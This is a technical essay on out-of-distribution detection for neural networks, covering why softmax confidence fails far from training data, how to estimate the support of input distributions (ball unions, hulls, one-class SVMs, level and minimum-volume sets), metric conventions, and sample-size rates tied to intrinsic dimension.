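# Estimating the support of deployment inputs for out-of-distribution detection in neural networks

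## Which inputs a neural network can be trusted on

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs unlike those a neural network was trained on. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then given a photograph of an aeroplane. The classifier's final step, the softmax, turns its outputs for "cat" and "dog" into probabilities that add up to one, which leaves no probability for "neither". If the aeroplane shares a feature that separated dogs from cats in training, the probability of "dog" can be close to one.

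Test results don't reveal this. The engineer may have measured 99% accuracy on a thousand held-back photographs, but they all showed cats or dogs, so the figure applies only to similar photographs. The practical problem is to work out which inputs are similar enough. A detector is a program that runs alongside the network and flags inputs that seem too different, ideally before anyone acts on the network's output.

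### Distributions, supports and shifts

A distribution assigns probabilities to sets of possible inputs. People photographing their pets produce some images often, others rarely, and most arrangements of pixels practically never. The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set (one that includes its own boundary) that contains all the probability, which is roughly the set of inputs that can occur. For a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, the support is the interval from 0 to 1. For a normally distributed number, it is the whole number line, even though 99.7% of draws land within three standard deviations of the mean. People estimating a support therefore often settle for a smaller set that holds most of the probability.

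Engineers can't observe the distribution itself, so they must infer it from a reference sample, usually the training or validation data. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the reference sample, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The input alone may not reveal its origin, because two different distributions can produce some of the same images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work and proposed a strict one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detectors. It requires regions that contain as much of the new distribution's probability as one likes and essentially none of the old one's. Two bell curves fail this test however far apart their centres are, because they always overlap.

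Inputs can differ from the reference sample through semantic shift or covariate shift. In semantic shift, the input is of a kind the network has no label for, like the aeroplane. In covariate shift, the input density p(x) changes but p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

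Whether a detector should flag a covariate shift depends on the application. Zhang and colleagues count a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution, since a good classifier should still recognise the dog. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), defines the task more broadly, as finding inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". It illustrates the second case with medical imaging, where it may be safest to accept predictions only on images that match the training distribution exactly.

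### Three regions that people confuse

Talk of "the inputs the network can handle" tends to run together three different sets. The reference region is the support of the distribution behind the reference sample. The deployment region contains the inputs that arrive once the network is in use. The competence region contains the inputs on which the network's answers are good enough. For a classifier f, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, write the competence region as

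D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the correct answer for x, and they name it the scope of the model.

Engineers would like the deployment region to lie inside the reference region, and the reference region inside the competence region. Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector to illustrate how this goes wrong. In a car built for the European market, a Chinese sign falls outside the conditions that the designers planned for. A rare European sign falls within those conditions, but the training set may hold too few pictures of it for the network to learn. (The network can also fail on a sign that the data did cover, and no map of the reference region will reveal that.)

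The competence region can also extend beyond the reference region. Guérin and colleagues brightened images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by factors of 2, 3 and 4. A classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, respectively. It is hard to say at which factor the images stop being in-distribution. A detector that flagged everything at factor 2 would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

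Detectors estimate the reference region and use it as a stand-in for the competence region. This is understandable, because a sample from the reference region is available, while mapping the competence region would require correct answers for inputs that nobody has collected yet. Guérin and colleagues accept that detectors will learn from the training data but object to evaluating them against the reference region. They point out that it is easy to check on a labelled test set which of the network's errors a detector catches, and argue that researchers should report this. This seems right for evaluation, though a labelled test set covers only the kinds of input that somebody thought to include.

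The trusted region is the set of inputs on which people accept the network's output without further checks. A detector sets its boundary. A good trusted region stays inside the competence region and still covers most of the deployment region. A detector that flags every input would prevent unchecked errors, but people could never use the network's output without further checks.

Guérin and colleagues call an input "out-of-model-scope" if the network gets it wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the phrase for an image in which a runway-locating network detects too few of the features its task depends on.

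### Why the network's confidence does not mark the boundary

In ReLU networks, a large class whose units compute max(0, t), the softmax probability rises as inputs move away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018).

Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided convex pieces. On each piece the output for class k is an affine function, f_k(x) = ⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k. Now take an input x and scale it up to αx, with α growing without limit. Because the pieces are convex and finite in number, the path must eventually enter one piece and stay there. Within that piece the lead of the top class k over any other class j is

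α⟨v_k − v_j, x⟩ + (a_k − a_j),

which grows in proportion to α. Softmax depends on the exponentials of these leads, so the probability of class k tends to one. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, on the condition that no two classes have the same vector v on a piece, and Hein and colleagues think it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this.

The researchers also scaled up random noise to find the smallest scaling factor α at which an ordinary network reached 99.9% confidence. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. The theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum and so images cannot be scaled indefinitely. But when the researchers forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence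 on at least 98.7% of it.

*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) restates the theorem for networks that predict a patient's disease score from a brain scan and a future date. For these networks, the "far away" behaviour begins at horizons of practical interest, such as a few years past the observed data. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) caution that results about ReLU networks do not automatically apply to the smooth activation functions in common use, although in the case they measured, the predictions of a network with one such function, GELU, also went wrong on both sides of its data.

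Some networks avoid this behaviour. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, in which each training point contributes a term that shrinks with distance. Far from all the training points, the outputs become nearly equal and the probabilities approach 1/K for K classes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitably constructed extra class keeps an ordinary network's confidence from growing arbitrarily high. This helps less with the aeroplane, which is unfamiliar but not far away in the theorem's sense, since its pixel values are as ordinary as a dog's.

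Confidence still has some value as a signal. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images and 80% on images of house numbers. A detector can exploit that difference, but it was only observed in a test, and nothing in the training enforces it.

### Ambient and intrinsic dimension

If the network does not supply the region, we have to estimate it from the sample, which seems infeasible because the input space is so large. A greyscale photograph of 200 by 200 pixels, for example, is a point in a space with 40,000 coordinates, one for each pixel. The number of coordinates is the ambient dimension, D.

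Suppose, though, that the photographs all show one china dog on a turntable, under fixed light and from a fixed camera. Only the angle of the turntable varies. As it turns, thousands of pixel values change together, and the point representing the photograph moves along a closed curve in the 40,000-dimensional space. One number gives its position on the curve, so the intrinsic dimension, d, is 1. If the camera can also move up and down, two numbers are needed and the photographs form a curved surface, with d = 2.

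Such curves and surfaces are manifolds, which are sets that look like ordinary d-dimensional space near each of their points. The manifold hypothesis is that real high-dimensional data lies on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. This is an empirical claim, and it may hold better for some data than for others. "Near" allows for deviations such as sensor noise, which pushes each photograph slightly off the curve.

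The turntable example also shows why the shape of the region matters. Averaging the photographs of the dog facing left and facing right pixel by pixel gives an image exactly halfway between the two, but it is a double exposure that the camera would never produce. A detector that accepted everything between known examples would accept this image.

### Scores, thresholds and how to grade them

Many detectors work on a network's internal activations instead of pixels. A classifier is a chain of layers, and the activations of its last hidden layer form a list of numbers that the final layer converts into class outputs. The space of internal activations is called the feature space. Distances in it may track an image's content better than pixel distances do, but only for content that was useful for the training task. Valentin and colleagues find three targets for monitoring in the guidance of EASA,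 the European aviation safety agency: a network's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation.

A detector computes a score S(x) for each input x, with the sign chosen so that stranger inputs score higher. It flags x when S(x) is at or above a threshold λ and accepts it otherwise, so the trusted region is the set of inputs with S(x) < λ. Changing λ makes this region larger or smaller without changing how the detector ranks inputs.

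AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well a detector ranks OOD inputs above in-distribution ones. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher strangeness score than a random in-distribution input, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In the test on house numbers, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence had an AUROC of 0.85.

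FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Researchers define it in two opposite ways, depending on which class they count as positive. From here on, it means the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Li and colleagues use it this way, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) instead set the threshold to detect 95% of OOD inputs, so FPR@95 is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as OOD.

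The two numbers can differ widely. Suppose the scores of in-distribution inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of OOD inputs are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. A threshold of 1.64 accepts 95% of the in-distribution inputs, but about 25% of the OOD inputs also score below it. Catching 95% of the OOD inputs requires lowering the threshold to −0.29, which flags about 61% of the in-distribution inputs as OOD. Both error rates come from the same detector, which has an AUROC of 0.91.

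Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, list papers that treat in-distribution inputs as positive and papers that treat OOD inputs as positive. They observe that these papers cite one another while switching between the two conventions without comment. The convention also changed between versions of the OpenOOD benchmark. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) treated in-distribution inputs as positive in the first version, *OpenOOD*, and Zhang and colleagues made OOD inputs positive in version 1.5. Anyone comparing FPR@95 figures across papers has to check first which inputs each paper counts as positive.

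### The steps of a detector

Almost every detector follows the same sequence, whatever the mathematics inside it.

1. Collect a reference sample. For the pet classifier this means photographs of cats and dogs, preferably from the source that will supply its inputs in use.
2. Choose a representation, such as the raw pixels or the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Use the sample, in that representation, to estimate a region or to fit a score that rises as inputs become less familiar.
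4. Set the threshold, often so that 95% of held-back in-distribution inputs pass.
5. Decide what happens to an input that the detector flags. Yang, Zhou and colleagues mention rejecting it or handing it to a person, as when a self-driving car alerts the driver and gives up control. Hodge and colleagues want developers to settle this before deployment, including who assesses the alert and how they fix its cause. For the aeroplane it may be enough to withhold the answer "dog" and ask for another photograph.

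## Estimating a region from samples

In 1980 the statisticians Luc Devroye and Gary Wise posed two problems about detecting abnormal behaviour in a system when engineers have only samples of its normal behaviour. The first is to decide whether a single new observation lies in the support of the distribution behind those samples. The second is to decide, using samples from another distribution, whether the support of that distribution lies inside the support of the original one.

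A detector must solve the single-observation problem for every input it receives. The two-batch problem is the deployment question of whether the deployment region lies inside the reference region. Both problems require an estimate of the reference region, and the available estimators differ mainly in what they assume about the space between the samples.

To compare them, suppose each input is a single number and the reference sample is 1.0, 1.4, 2.1, 2.3 and 5.0. Should a detector accept 3.5, which falls in the gap between 2.3 and 5.0?

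### Balls around the samples

Devroye and Wise's own estimator puts a ball of radius r around each of the n samples and takes the union:

Ŝ = B(x₁, r) ∪ B(x₂, r) ∪ … ∪ B(xₙ, r).

A new input lies in Ŝ exactly when its distance to the nearest sample is at most r. On the number line, a ball is an interval, and with r = 0.5 the five intervals merge into [0.5, 2.8] and [4.5, 5.5]. The nearest sample to 3.5 is 2.3, at a distance of 1.2, so 3.5 is outside Ŝ. Some detectors apply the same rule to a network's activations.

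With r = 0.1, the region breaks into four intervals, [0.9, 1.1], [1.3, 1.5], [2.0, 2.4] and [4.9, 5.1]. A detector would now flag 1.2, although it lies between two samples that are close together. With r = 1.5, the intervals merge into [−0.5, 6.5], which contains 3.5 but also extends 1.5 beyond the outermost samples on each side.

The estimator is consistent, meaning that its error vanishes as the sample grows, if r shrinks to 0 while n·r^D grows without limit. The radius has to shrink because a ball can stick out of the true region by as much as r. The condition on n·r^D keeps the radius from shrinking so fast that holes remain. For example, if inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and r = 1/n, the interval within r of a typical point contains two samples on average, whatever n is, and has about an e⁻², or 14%, chance of containing none. So about 14% of the region remains uncovered however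 much data the engineer collects. With r = 1/√n, the average count is 2√n, and the holes disappear as n grows.

The error here is the probability of the part where the estimated and true regions differ. *Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds* (Calder, Park and Slepčev, 2021) states that the error converges to zero in probability if n·r^D grows without limit. Almost sure convergence, a stronger guarantee, also requires n·r^D to grow faster than log n. *A Plug-in Approach to Support Estimation* (Cuevas and Fraiman, 1997) notes that Devroye and Wise's result is unusually general because it holds for a support of any shape.

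This kind of error allows the estimate to miss places where inputs are rare. A stricter measure is the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from a point of either set to the other set. Cuevas (2009) observes in *Set estimation* that under this distance the sample itself, with no balls around it, can already be a consistent estimate of the support, because the samples eventually come close to every point. But the sample would be useless as a trusted region, since a new input almost never coincides with an old one. A detector needs a good estimate of the boundary.

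Cuevas quotes a radius that achieves this:

r = C · (log n / n)^(1/D), with C > (2 / (δ·ω_D))^(1/D).

Here ω_D is the volume of a ball of radius 1, and every small ball centred in the region must have a probability of at least δ times its volume. The region must also be smooth enough for a ball to roll around the outside of its boundary and touch every boundary point. Then, once the sample is large enough, the estimated region and its boundary both lie within a Hausdorff distance r of the true ones. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, δ is one half, because half of a ball centred at an endpoint lies outside the region. C must then exceed 2, and the radius for 1,000 samples is about 0.014.

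Engineers don't know δ, though, and they can't tell from the theorem when the sample is large enough. They can instead choose r from the data by leaving out each sample in turn and measuring its distance to the nearest other sample. In the example, these distances are 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 2.7. A radius of 0.4 covers four of the five left-out samples. The fifth is isolated, and covering it requires a radius of 2.7 around every sample, which expands the region to [−1.7, 7.7].

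### Hulls and polynomial boundaries

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If the support is convex, the natural estimate is the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the sample. In the example, the hull is [1.0, 5.0], which includes 3.5. A hull never extends past the outermost samples, so it excludes 0.9, which the balls of radius 0.5 include. Cuevas does not consider this inward bias important for large samples.

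The assumption that the region is convex is a bigger problem. When conservation biologists outline a land plant's range with the convex hull of its sightings, the outline can include open sea. Similarly, the convex hull of the china dog photographs contains the double exposure.

The α-convex hull relaxes the assumption. It is what remains of the space after removing every open ball of radius α that contains no sample. With α = 0.5 in the example, the only gap between samples wide enough for an empty ball is the one from 2.3 to 5.0, so the hull consists of [1.0, 2.3] and the single point 5.0. It excludes 3.5 and, unlike the union of balls around the samples, does not extend past them.

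The estimate is hard to compute. Vu, Bachoc and Pauwels (2020), in *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function*, mention a fast membership test in two dimensions but know of no similarly efficient one in higher dimensions. Finding the boundary of a union of balls is also hard. According to Calder and colleagues, it involves dividing the space between the samples into simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional relatives), whose number can grow like n^⌈D/2⌉ for n samples in D dimensions. For 1,000 samples in ten dimensions, that is on the order of 10¹⁵ simplices. Checking whether one input lies inside the union is much easier because it requires computing only n distances.

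Vu and colleagues study a boundary made from polynomials. For an input z, they take all polynomials P up to a chosen degree with P(z) = 1 and find the one whose squared values at the samples have the smallest average. That average is the empirical Christoffel function at z, and the estimated region contains the inputs where it exceeds a threshold. If z lies away from the data, some polynomial can equal 1 at z and still be close to zero at every sample, which makes the average small.

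The degree acts much like the radius. In the example, degree 1 gives 0.60 at 3.5 and 0.22 at 5.0, so any threshold that includes the sample at 5.0 also includes the gap. Degree 4 gives 0.20 at every sample and about 0.0002 at 3.5. The method inverts a matrix with one row for each monomial and needs no optimisation. Degree 4 in six dimensions gives 210 monomials. For a photograph of 200 by 200 pixels, even degree 2 would give about 800 million, and the number of samples should be larger than the number of monomials.

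### Why most methods leave out part of the support

Suppose one input in a million comes from a faulty camera and lies at a distance L from the others. A sample of 1,000 inputs has a 99.9% chance of containing no such input. The sample will then look the same whether L is 10 or 10 billion, or if there is no faulty camera, but the support is different in each case. A rare point can be arbitrarily far from the rest of the support, so no sample size guarantees a small Hausdorff error for every distribution.

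Even a perfect estimate of the support can be useless for detection. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, the support is the whole number line, so the detector would never flag anything.

For these reasons most methods estimate a region that holds a set share of the probability, say 95%. These methods can leave out the faulty camera, whatever L is. Cuevas calls such a region the "substantial support", since the rest of the support may be almost empty. With a 95% region, the detector flags 5% of legitimate inputs, and these tend to come from unusual but genuine conditions. A larger sample makes the estimate of the region more accurate but does not reduce that 5%.

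### Level sets and minimum-volume sets

If p is the density of the inputs, the level set at c is {x : p(x) ≥ c}. The direct way to estimate it is to estimate the density and apply the threshold to the estimate. A kernel density estimate places a small bump K on each sample and averages them:

p̂(x) = (1 / (n·h^D)) · Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ) / h),

where h is the width of the bumps. With bell-shaped bumps of width 0.5, the estimated density in the example is about 0.01 at 3.5, 0.16 at 5.0 and between 0.29 and 0.39 at the other four samples. A level of 0.1 excludes the gap and keeps the isolated sample, while a level of 0.2 excludes both.

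Cuevas and Fraiman explain why setting c = 0 fails to recover the full support. A bell-shaped bump is positive everywhere, so the estimated region would be the whole space. If the bumps are round and end at a finite distance, the result is the union of balls again. They propose using a small positive c that shrinks toward zero as the sample grows.

The balls can also estimate a level set directly. *DBSCAN* (2017), a paper on the clustering algorithm of that name, draws balls only around samples in dense places. If we require at least one other sample within 0.5, the sample at 5.0 gets no ball and the region in the example shrinks to [0.5, 2.8].

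It is hard to choose c sensibly, because its meaning depends on the units. A density of 0.16 per metre is 0.0016 per centimetre. Scott and Nowak (2005), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, therefore prefer to fix the share of probability, α, and look for the smallest set that holds it:

G*_α = the set G with the smallest volume μ(G) such that P(G) ≥ α.

Changing the units multiplies every volume by the same factor, so the smallest set remains the smallest. Under mild conditions, a minimum-volume set is also a level set of the density, with the level chosen so that the set contains probability α. Estimating the full support corresponds to α = 1.

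To estimate the region from the sample alone, we have to restrict which sets we consider. In the example, four isolated points contain 80% of the sample and have zero length, so without a restriction we would choose them as the smallest set. If we consider only intervals, the shortest one that contains 80% of the sample is [1.0, 2.3].

For a finite list of candidate sets, Scott and Nowak choose the smallest candidate whose share of the sample is at least α − ε/2, where ε is a tolerance. They prove that the chosen set holds a true probability of at least α − ε, and is no larger than the smallest candidate that truly holds α, except with a probability of at most

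2 · (number of candidates) · exp(−n·ε²/2).

With a million candidates, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this requires about 14,000 samples. The bound holds for any distribution and does not depend on the dimension or shape of the true region. But it compares the chosen set only with the other candidates. If none of them resembles the true minimum-volume set, the estimate will be poor no matter how many samples there are.

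### The one-class support vector machine

Listing candidate sets is impractical for complicated regions. *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues, 1999) introduced a method that finds a flexible region by solving a single optimisation problem. The region should be "simple", and a new draw from the distribution should fall outside it with a probability chosen in advance. A journal version, *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, followed in 2001.

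The method, now known as the one-class support vector machine, measures the similarity of two inputs with a kernel, often k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²). This equals 1 for identical inputs and falls toward 0 as they move apart. Mathematically, it is the inner product of two vectors Φ(x) and Φ(y) in a space with very many dimensions. The method looks for a flat surface in that space that separates most of the samples from the origin and lies as far from the origin as possible. It chooses a direction w, an offset b and an allowance ξᵢ for each sample so as to

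minimise ½‖w‖² − b + (1 / (νn)) · Σᵢ ξᵢ,

subject to ⟨w, Φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ b − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

A sample with ξᵢ > 0 lies on the wrong side of the surface, outside the region, and adds to the cost. Nobody has to compute Φ, because the solution depends on the inputs only through the kernel. The region is the set of inputs x with

Σᵢ aᵢ·k(xᵢ, x) ≥ b,

where the weights aᵢ add up to 1 and each lies between 0 and 1/(νn). Samples with a positive weight are the support vectors, and the others have no effect on the region.

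The parameter ν lies between 0 and 1 and limits each sample's weight to at most 1/(νn). Every sample outside the region has this maximum weight, and the weights add up to 1, so at most νn samples can lie outside. This makes ν an upper bound on the fraction of outliers. At least νn samples must have nonzero weight for the total to reach 1, so ν is also a lower bound on the fraction of support vectors.

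In the example with σ = 0.5 and ν = 0.4, up to two outliers are allowed, but the solution has none. The isolated sample 5.0 receives the largest weight, 0.34, and lies exactly on the boundary. The sum for 3.5 is 0.02, below the offset b of 0.34, so 3.5 falls outside. At ν = 0.6, up to three outliers are allowed, but 5.0 is the only one. On small samples, ν need not equal the share of flagged inputs, and it does not bound the share of future inputs that fall outside.

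The width σ affects the region as much as ν does. When σ is very small, each sample resembles only itself, and the region shrinks toward the sample points. When ν = 1, all the weights equal 1/n, and the sum is a kernel density estimate up to a constant factor. For smaller ν, the method can describe the region with fewer samples than a density estimate uses. Scott and Nowak (2005) called the method computationally efficient but noted that nobody knew how close its region comes to the true minimum-volume set.

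### The reference measure behind a density

A density is probability per unit of the recorded variable, so its level sets can depend on which variable is recorded. Suppose a sensor records light intensity, and the density is 0.2 at intensity 1 and 0.05 at intensity 10, so intensity 10 looks more unusual. If the sensor records the natural logarithm of intensity instead, each density is multiplied by the intensity, giving 0.2 and 0.5, and intensity 1 looks more unusual. The two recordings contain the same information but rank the intensities in opposite orders, and changing the threshold cannot make the rankings agree.

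Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, make the choice of reference measure explicit. The reference measure μ is a known distribution over the input space, and h(x) is the density of the data relative to μ. An input is anomalous if h(x) ≤ c, so μ and c together define what counts as an anomaly. Many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures, kernel density estimates and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly take μ to be uniform, so users who choose c may not realise that they have also chosen μ. Minimum-volume sets also depend on μ, which defines the volume being minimised.

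Once μ is explicit, finding the level set becomes a classification problem. Label the real samples +1, draw artificial samples from μ and label those −1. Give the real class a total weight of s = 1/(1 + c) and the artificial class the rest. The probability that an input x is real is then

s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s),

which exceeds one half exactly when h(x) > c. An ideal classifier trained on the two classes would therefore recover the level set. This justifies the common trick of inventing artificial anomalies and training a classifier to reject them, as long as the artificial samples really come from the μ that the user has in mind.

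The approach also gives engineers a way to compare regions without labelled anomalies. The classification error equals

(alarm rate + c · volume) / (1 + c),

where the alarm rate is the share of real samples outside the region and the volume is the share of artificial samples inside it. Engineers can estimate both from held-back samples. By contrast, Steinwart and colleagues knew of no way to estimate with guaranteed accuracy, from real samples alone, how far a region differs from the true level set, and they strongly doubted that one could exist.

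One test used 16 months of outgoing network traffic from one computer, summarised as 11,664 hourly records of 12 features, with μ uniform. A support vector classifier trained in this way and a mixture of Gaussians both had much lower error than the one-class support vector machine at nearly every level c. The error measure depends on μ, which the one-class method does not use, so this result is weaker evidence against that method than it looks. In another test, on artificial data that was close to Gaussian, fitting a single Gaussian worked best.

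If μ is uniform over images, almost every artificial sample looks like television static, and a classifier can tell static from photographs of pets without learning anything that would exclude a photograph of an aeroplane. Drawing the artificial samples from a broad collection of photographs would help, but it would change the definition of an anomaly to an image that is rare among pet photographs compared with photographs in general.

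### Whether deployment stays inside the region

Once the region is fixed, the engineer can compare the two batches by counting how many deployment inputs fall outside it. If m independent deployment inputs all fall inside, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most about 3/m of the deployment probability lies outside, or 0.3% for 1,000 inputs. The bound never reaches zero because the deployment sample, like the reference sample, can miss rare inputs. If the region was built to hold 95% of the reference probability, about 5% of inputs would fall outside even without any shift, so the engineer has to look for a clear excess over 5%.

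Stone (2026), in *PTED*, a software package for comparing samples, offers a test that needs no explicit region. It adds up the distances from each deployment input to all the reference samples. An input's p-value is

pᵢ = (1 + number of reference samples with at least as large a total) / (1 + number of reference samples),

so a small value means that the input is more remote than nearly all of the reference sample. The test combines these values into C = −2·Σᵢ log pᵢ and repeats the calculation after shuffling the labels "reference" and "deployment" many times. If the real C is larger than almost all of the shuffled ones, this is evidence that the deployment inputs reach outside the reference sample. Swapping the two samples generally changes the result, as it should, because one region can lie inside another without the reverse being true.

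Because C is a sum, many ordinary inputs can hide a few extreme ones, a weakness that Stone acknowledges. When the two distributions are the same, each input adds about 2 to C on average, so 1,000 inputs should give a total of about 2,000. Suppose there are 1,000 reference samples and 1,000 deployment inputs, of which 990 have p-values spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 and ten lie far outside. The 990 add about 608 and the ten add about 138. The total of 746 is well below 2,000, so the test would not detect the ten. Stone recommends plotting the individual p-values, which would make them visible.

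The plot does not help detect gaps, because a total distance measures only how far an input is from the sample as a whole. In the example, 3.5 has a total of 8.7 and the sample 5.0 has a total of 13.2, so 3.5 gets an unremarkable p-value of 2/6. If the photographs of the china dog lay on a circle, its centre would have a smaller total distance than any real photograph, and the test would rate it the most typical image. The balls exclude the centre if their radius is smaller than the circle's.

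## How dimension sets the number of samples needed

Every estimator of the reference region improves with more samples, at a rate that depends on the dimension. Suppose the inputs fill a unit cube in D dimensions and we want to know the region at a resolution of 0.1. Dividing each side into ten gives 10^D cells. If a cell contains no samples, we can't tell whether inputs never occur there or we happened to miss them, so we need at least one sample in each cell.

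Random samples often land in cells that already contain one, which raises the number needed further. Filling the 100 cells of a square takes 519 random samples on average. The 1,000 cells of a cube take about 7,500, and the 10 billion cells of a ten-dimensional cube take about 240 billion. The space of 200-by-200-pixel photographs would have 10^40,000 cells. Statisticians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

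The curse of dimensionality also applies to some bounds that do not contain D, such as Scott and Nowak's bound for picking the smallest adequate set from a list. With a million candidates, that bound required about 14,000 samples. If the list instead contains every region made of whole cells, it has 2^(10^D) candidates, and the same tolerance and confidence require about 58,000 samples in two dimensions, 560,000 in three and 5.5 trillion in ten.

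The count changes if the inputs lie on a curve or surface. The photographs of the china dog on its turntable form a closed curve. If the curve has length L, then L/0.1 arcs of length 0.1 cover it, whether the curve is in three dimensions or 40,000. Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues (2012), in *Minimax Manifold Estimation*, use the fact that (c/δ)^d balls of radius δ are enough to cover a smooth d-dimensional surface, where c is a constant and the exponent is d instead of D.

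### Hausdorff distance and reach

To turn this count into an error, we can use the Hausdorff distance again. For an estimated region S and the true region S′, it is

d_H(S, S′) = max{ max over x in S of d(x, S′), max over x′ in S′ of d(x′, S) },

where d(x, S′) is the distance from x to the nearest point of S′. Suppose the true region is the interval [0, 1]. The estimate [0, 1.3] has an error of 0.3, because the point 1.3 is that far from the truth. An estimate made of [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1] has an error of 0.1, because the missing point 0.5 is 0.1 from either piece. A single hole or bulge sets the error, however good the estimate is elsewhere. A detector that only has to be right on most inputs may therefore need fewer samples than the rates below suggest.

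The difficulty of estimating a surface also depends on its reach, τ, which is how far one can move away from the surface, in any direction, before the nearest point on it stops being unique. The centre of a circle is equally close to every point on it, so a circle's reach is its radius. A flat plane has infinite reach. If two sheets of a surface pass within 0.2 of each other, the reach is at most 0.1. A small reach therefore means the surface bends sharply somewhere or nearly touches itself.

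The reach τ also limits how far a surface departs from flatness. If x and y both lie on the surface, then y is within |y − x|²/(2τ) of the tangent space at x. This bound is a hundred times smaller when y is a tenth as far from x.

### The best achievable rates

Statisticians judge the difficulty of such a problem by its minimax risk, which is the smallest worst-case expected error that any estimator can achieve over the distributions under consideration. Aamari, Aaron and Levrard (2021), in *Minimax Boundary Estimation and Estimation with Boundary*, bring together the known rates for regions and surfaces and add the case of a curved surface with a rim. A disc, unlike a sphere, has a rim. The photographs of the china dog form a curve without a rim if the turntable goes all the way round. If it stops halfway, the curve's two endpoints are its rim.

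The table leaves out logarithmic factors. "Dimension" means D in the first two rows and d in the other two.

| Region | Error falls like | Samples needed to halve the error, dimension 10 | Dimension 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-dimensional | n^(−1/D) | 1,024 times as many | 1.1 billion times |
| Full-dimensional, smooth boundary | n^(−2/(D+1)) | 45 times | 46,341 times |
| Smooth surface, no rim | n^(−2/d) | 32 times | 32,768 times |
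| Smooth surface with a rim | n^(−2/(d+1)) | 45 times | 46,341 times |

The first row follows from counting cells. At most about n cells can be occupied by n samples, and n cells that fill a unit cube have sides of length n^(−1/D). The raw sample already achieves this rate. Knowing that the region is convex does not improve the rate, because a convex region can still have sharp corners that the sample misses.

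### Why flat patches beat the raw samples

If we draw 1,000 random samples from a circle of radius 1, the largest gap between neighbours is about 0.047 on average. The midpoint of that gap is then about 0.024 from its nearest sample, which is the Hausdorff error if we use the samples themselves as the estimate. If we instead use short straight segments tangent to the circle at each sample, just long enough to close the gaps, the error is at most 0.024²/2, or about 0.0003, which is roughly 80 times smaller.

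The same thing happens on any smooth d-dimensional surface without a rim. The gaps between n samples shrink like n^(−1/d), and the error from approximating the surface with flat patches shrinks like the square of the gap, n^(−2/d). We also have to estimate the direction of each patch from neighbouring samples, which adds error. Aamari and colleagues show that the error in direction is proportional to the gap, so across a patch as wide as the gap, it adds only another error proportional to the gap squared.

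None of these steps involves D. The gaps between samples depend on how many samples lie on the surface, and the surface's departure from flatness depends on its reach. Suppose we photograph the china dog at 400 by 400 pixels instead of 200 by 200, and each old pixel becomes four equal ones. D rises from 40,000 to 160,000 and every distance doubles, but the curve keeps its shape, so the same number of photographs gives the same accuracy relative to the curve's size.

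No method can improve on the rate n^(−2/d) if all we know about the surface's smoothness is a lower bound on its reach. *Manifold estimation and singular deconvolution under Hausdorff loss* (Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues, 2011) proves this by comparing a flat surface with one that has a smooth bump of height γ. The bound on reach limits how sharply the surface can bend, so the bump must be about √γ wide in each of its d directions and holds about γ^(d/2) of the probability. If n·γ^(d/2) is below 1, the sample will often contain no point from the bump, and then we can't tell the two surfaces apart. Setting n·γ^(d/2) equal to 1 gives γ = n^(−2/d).

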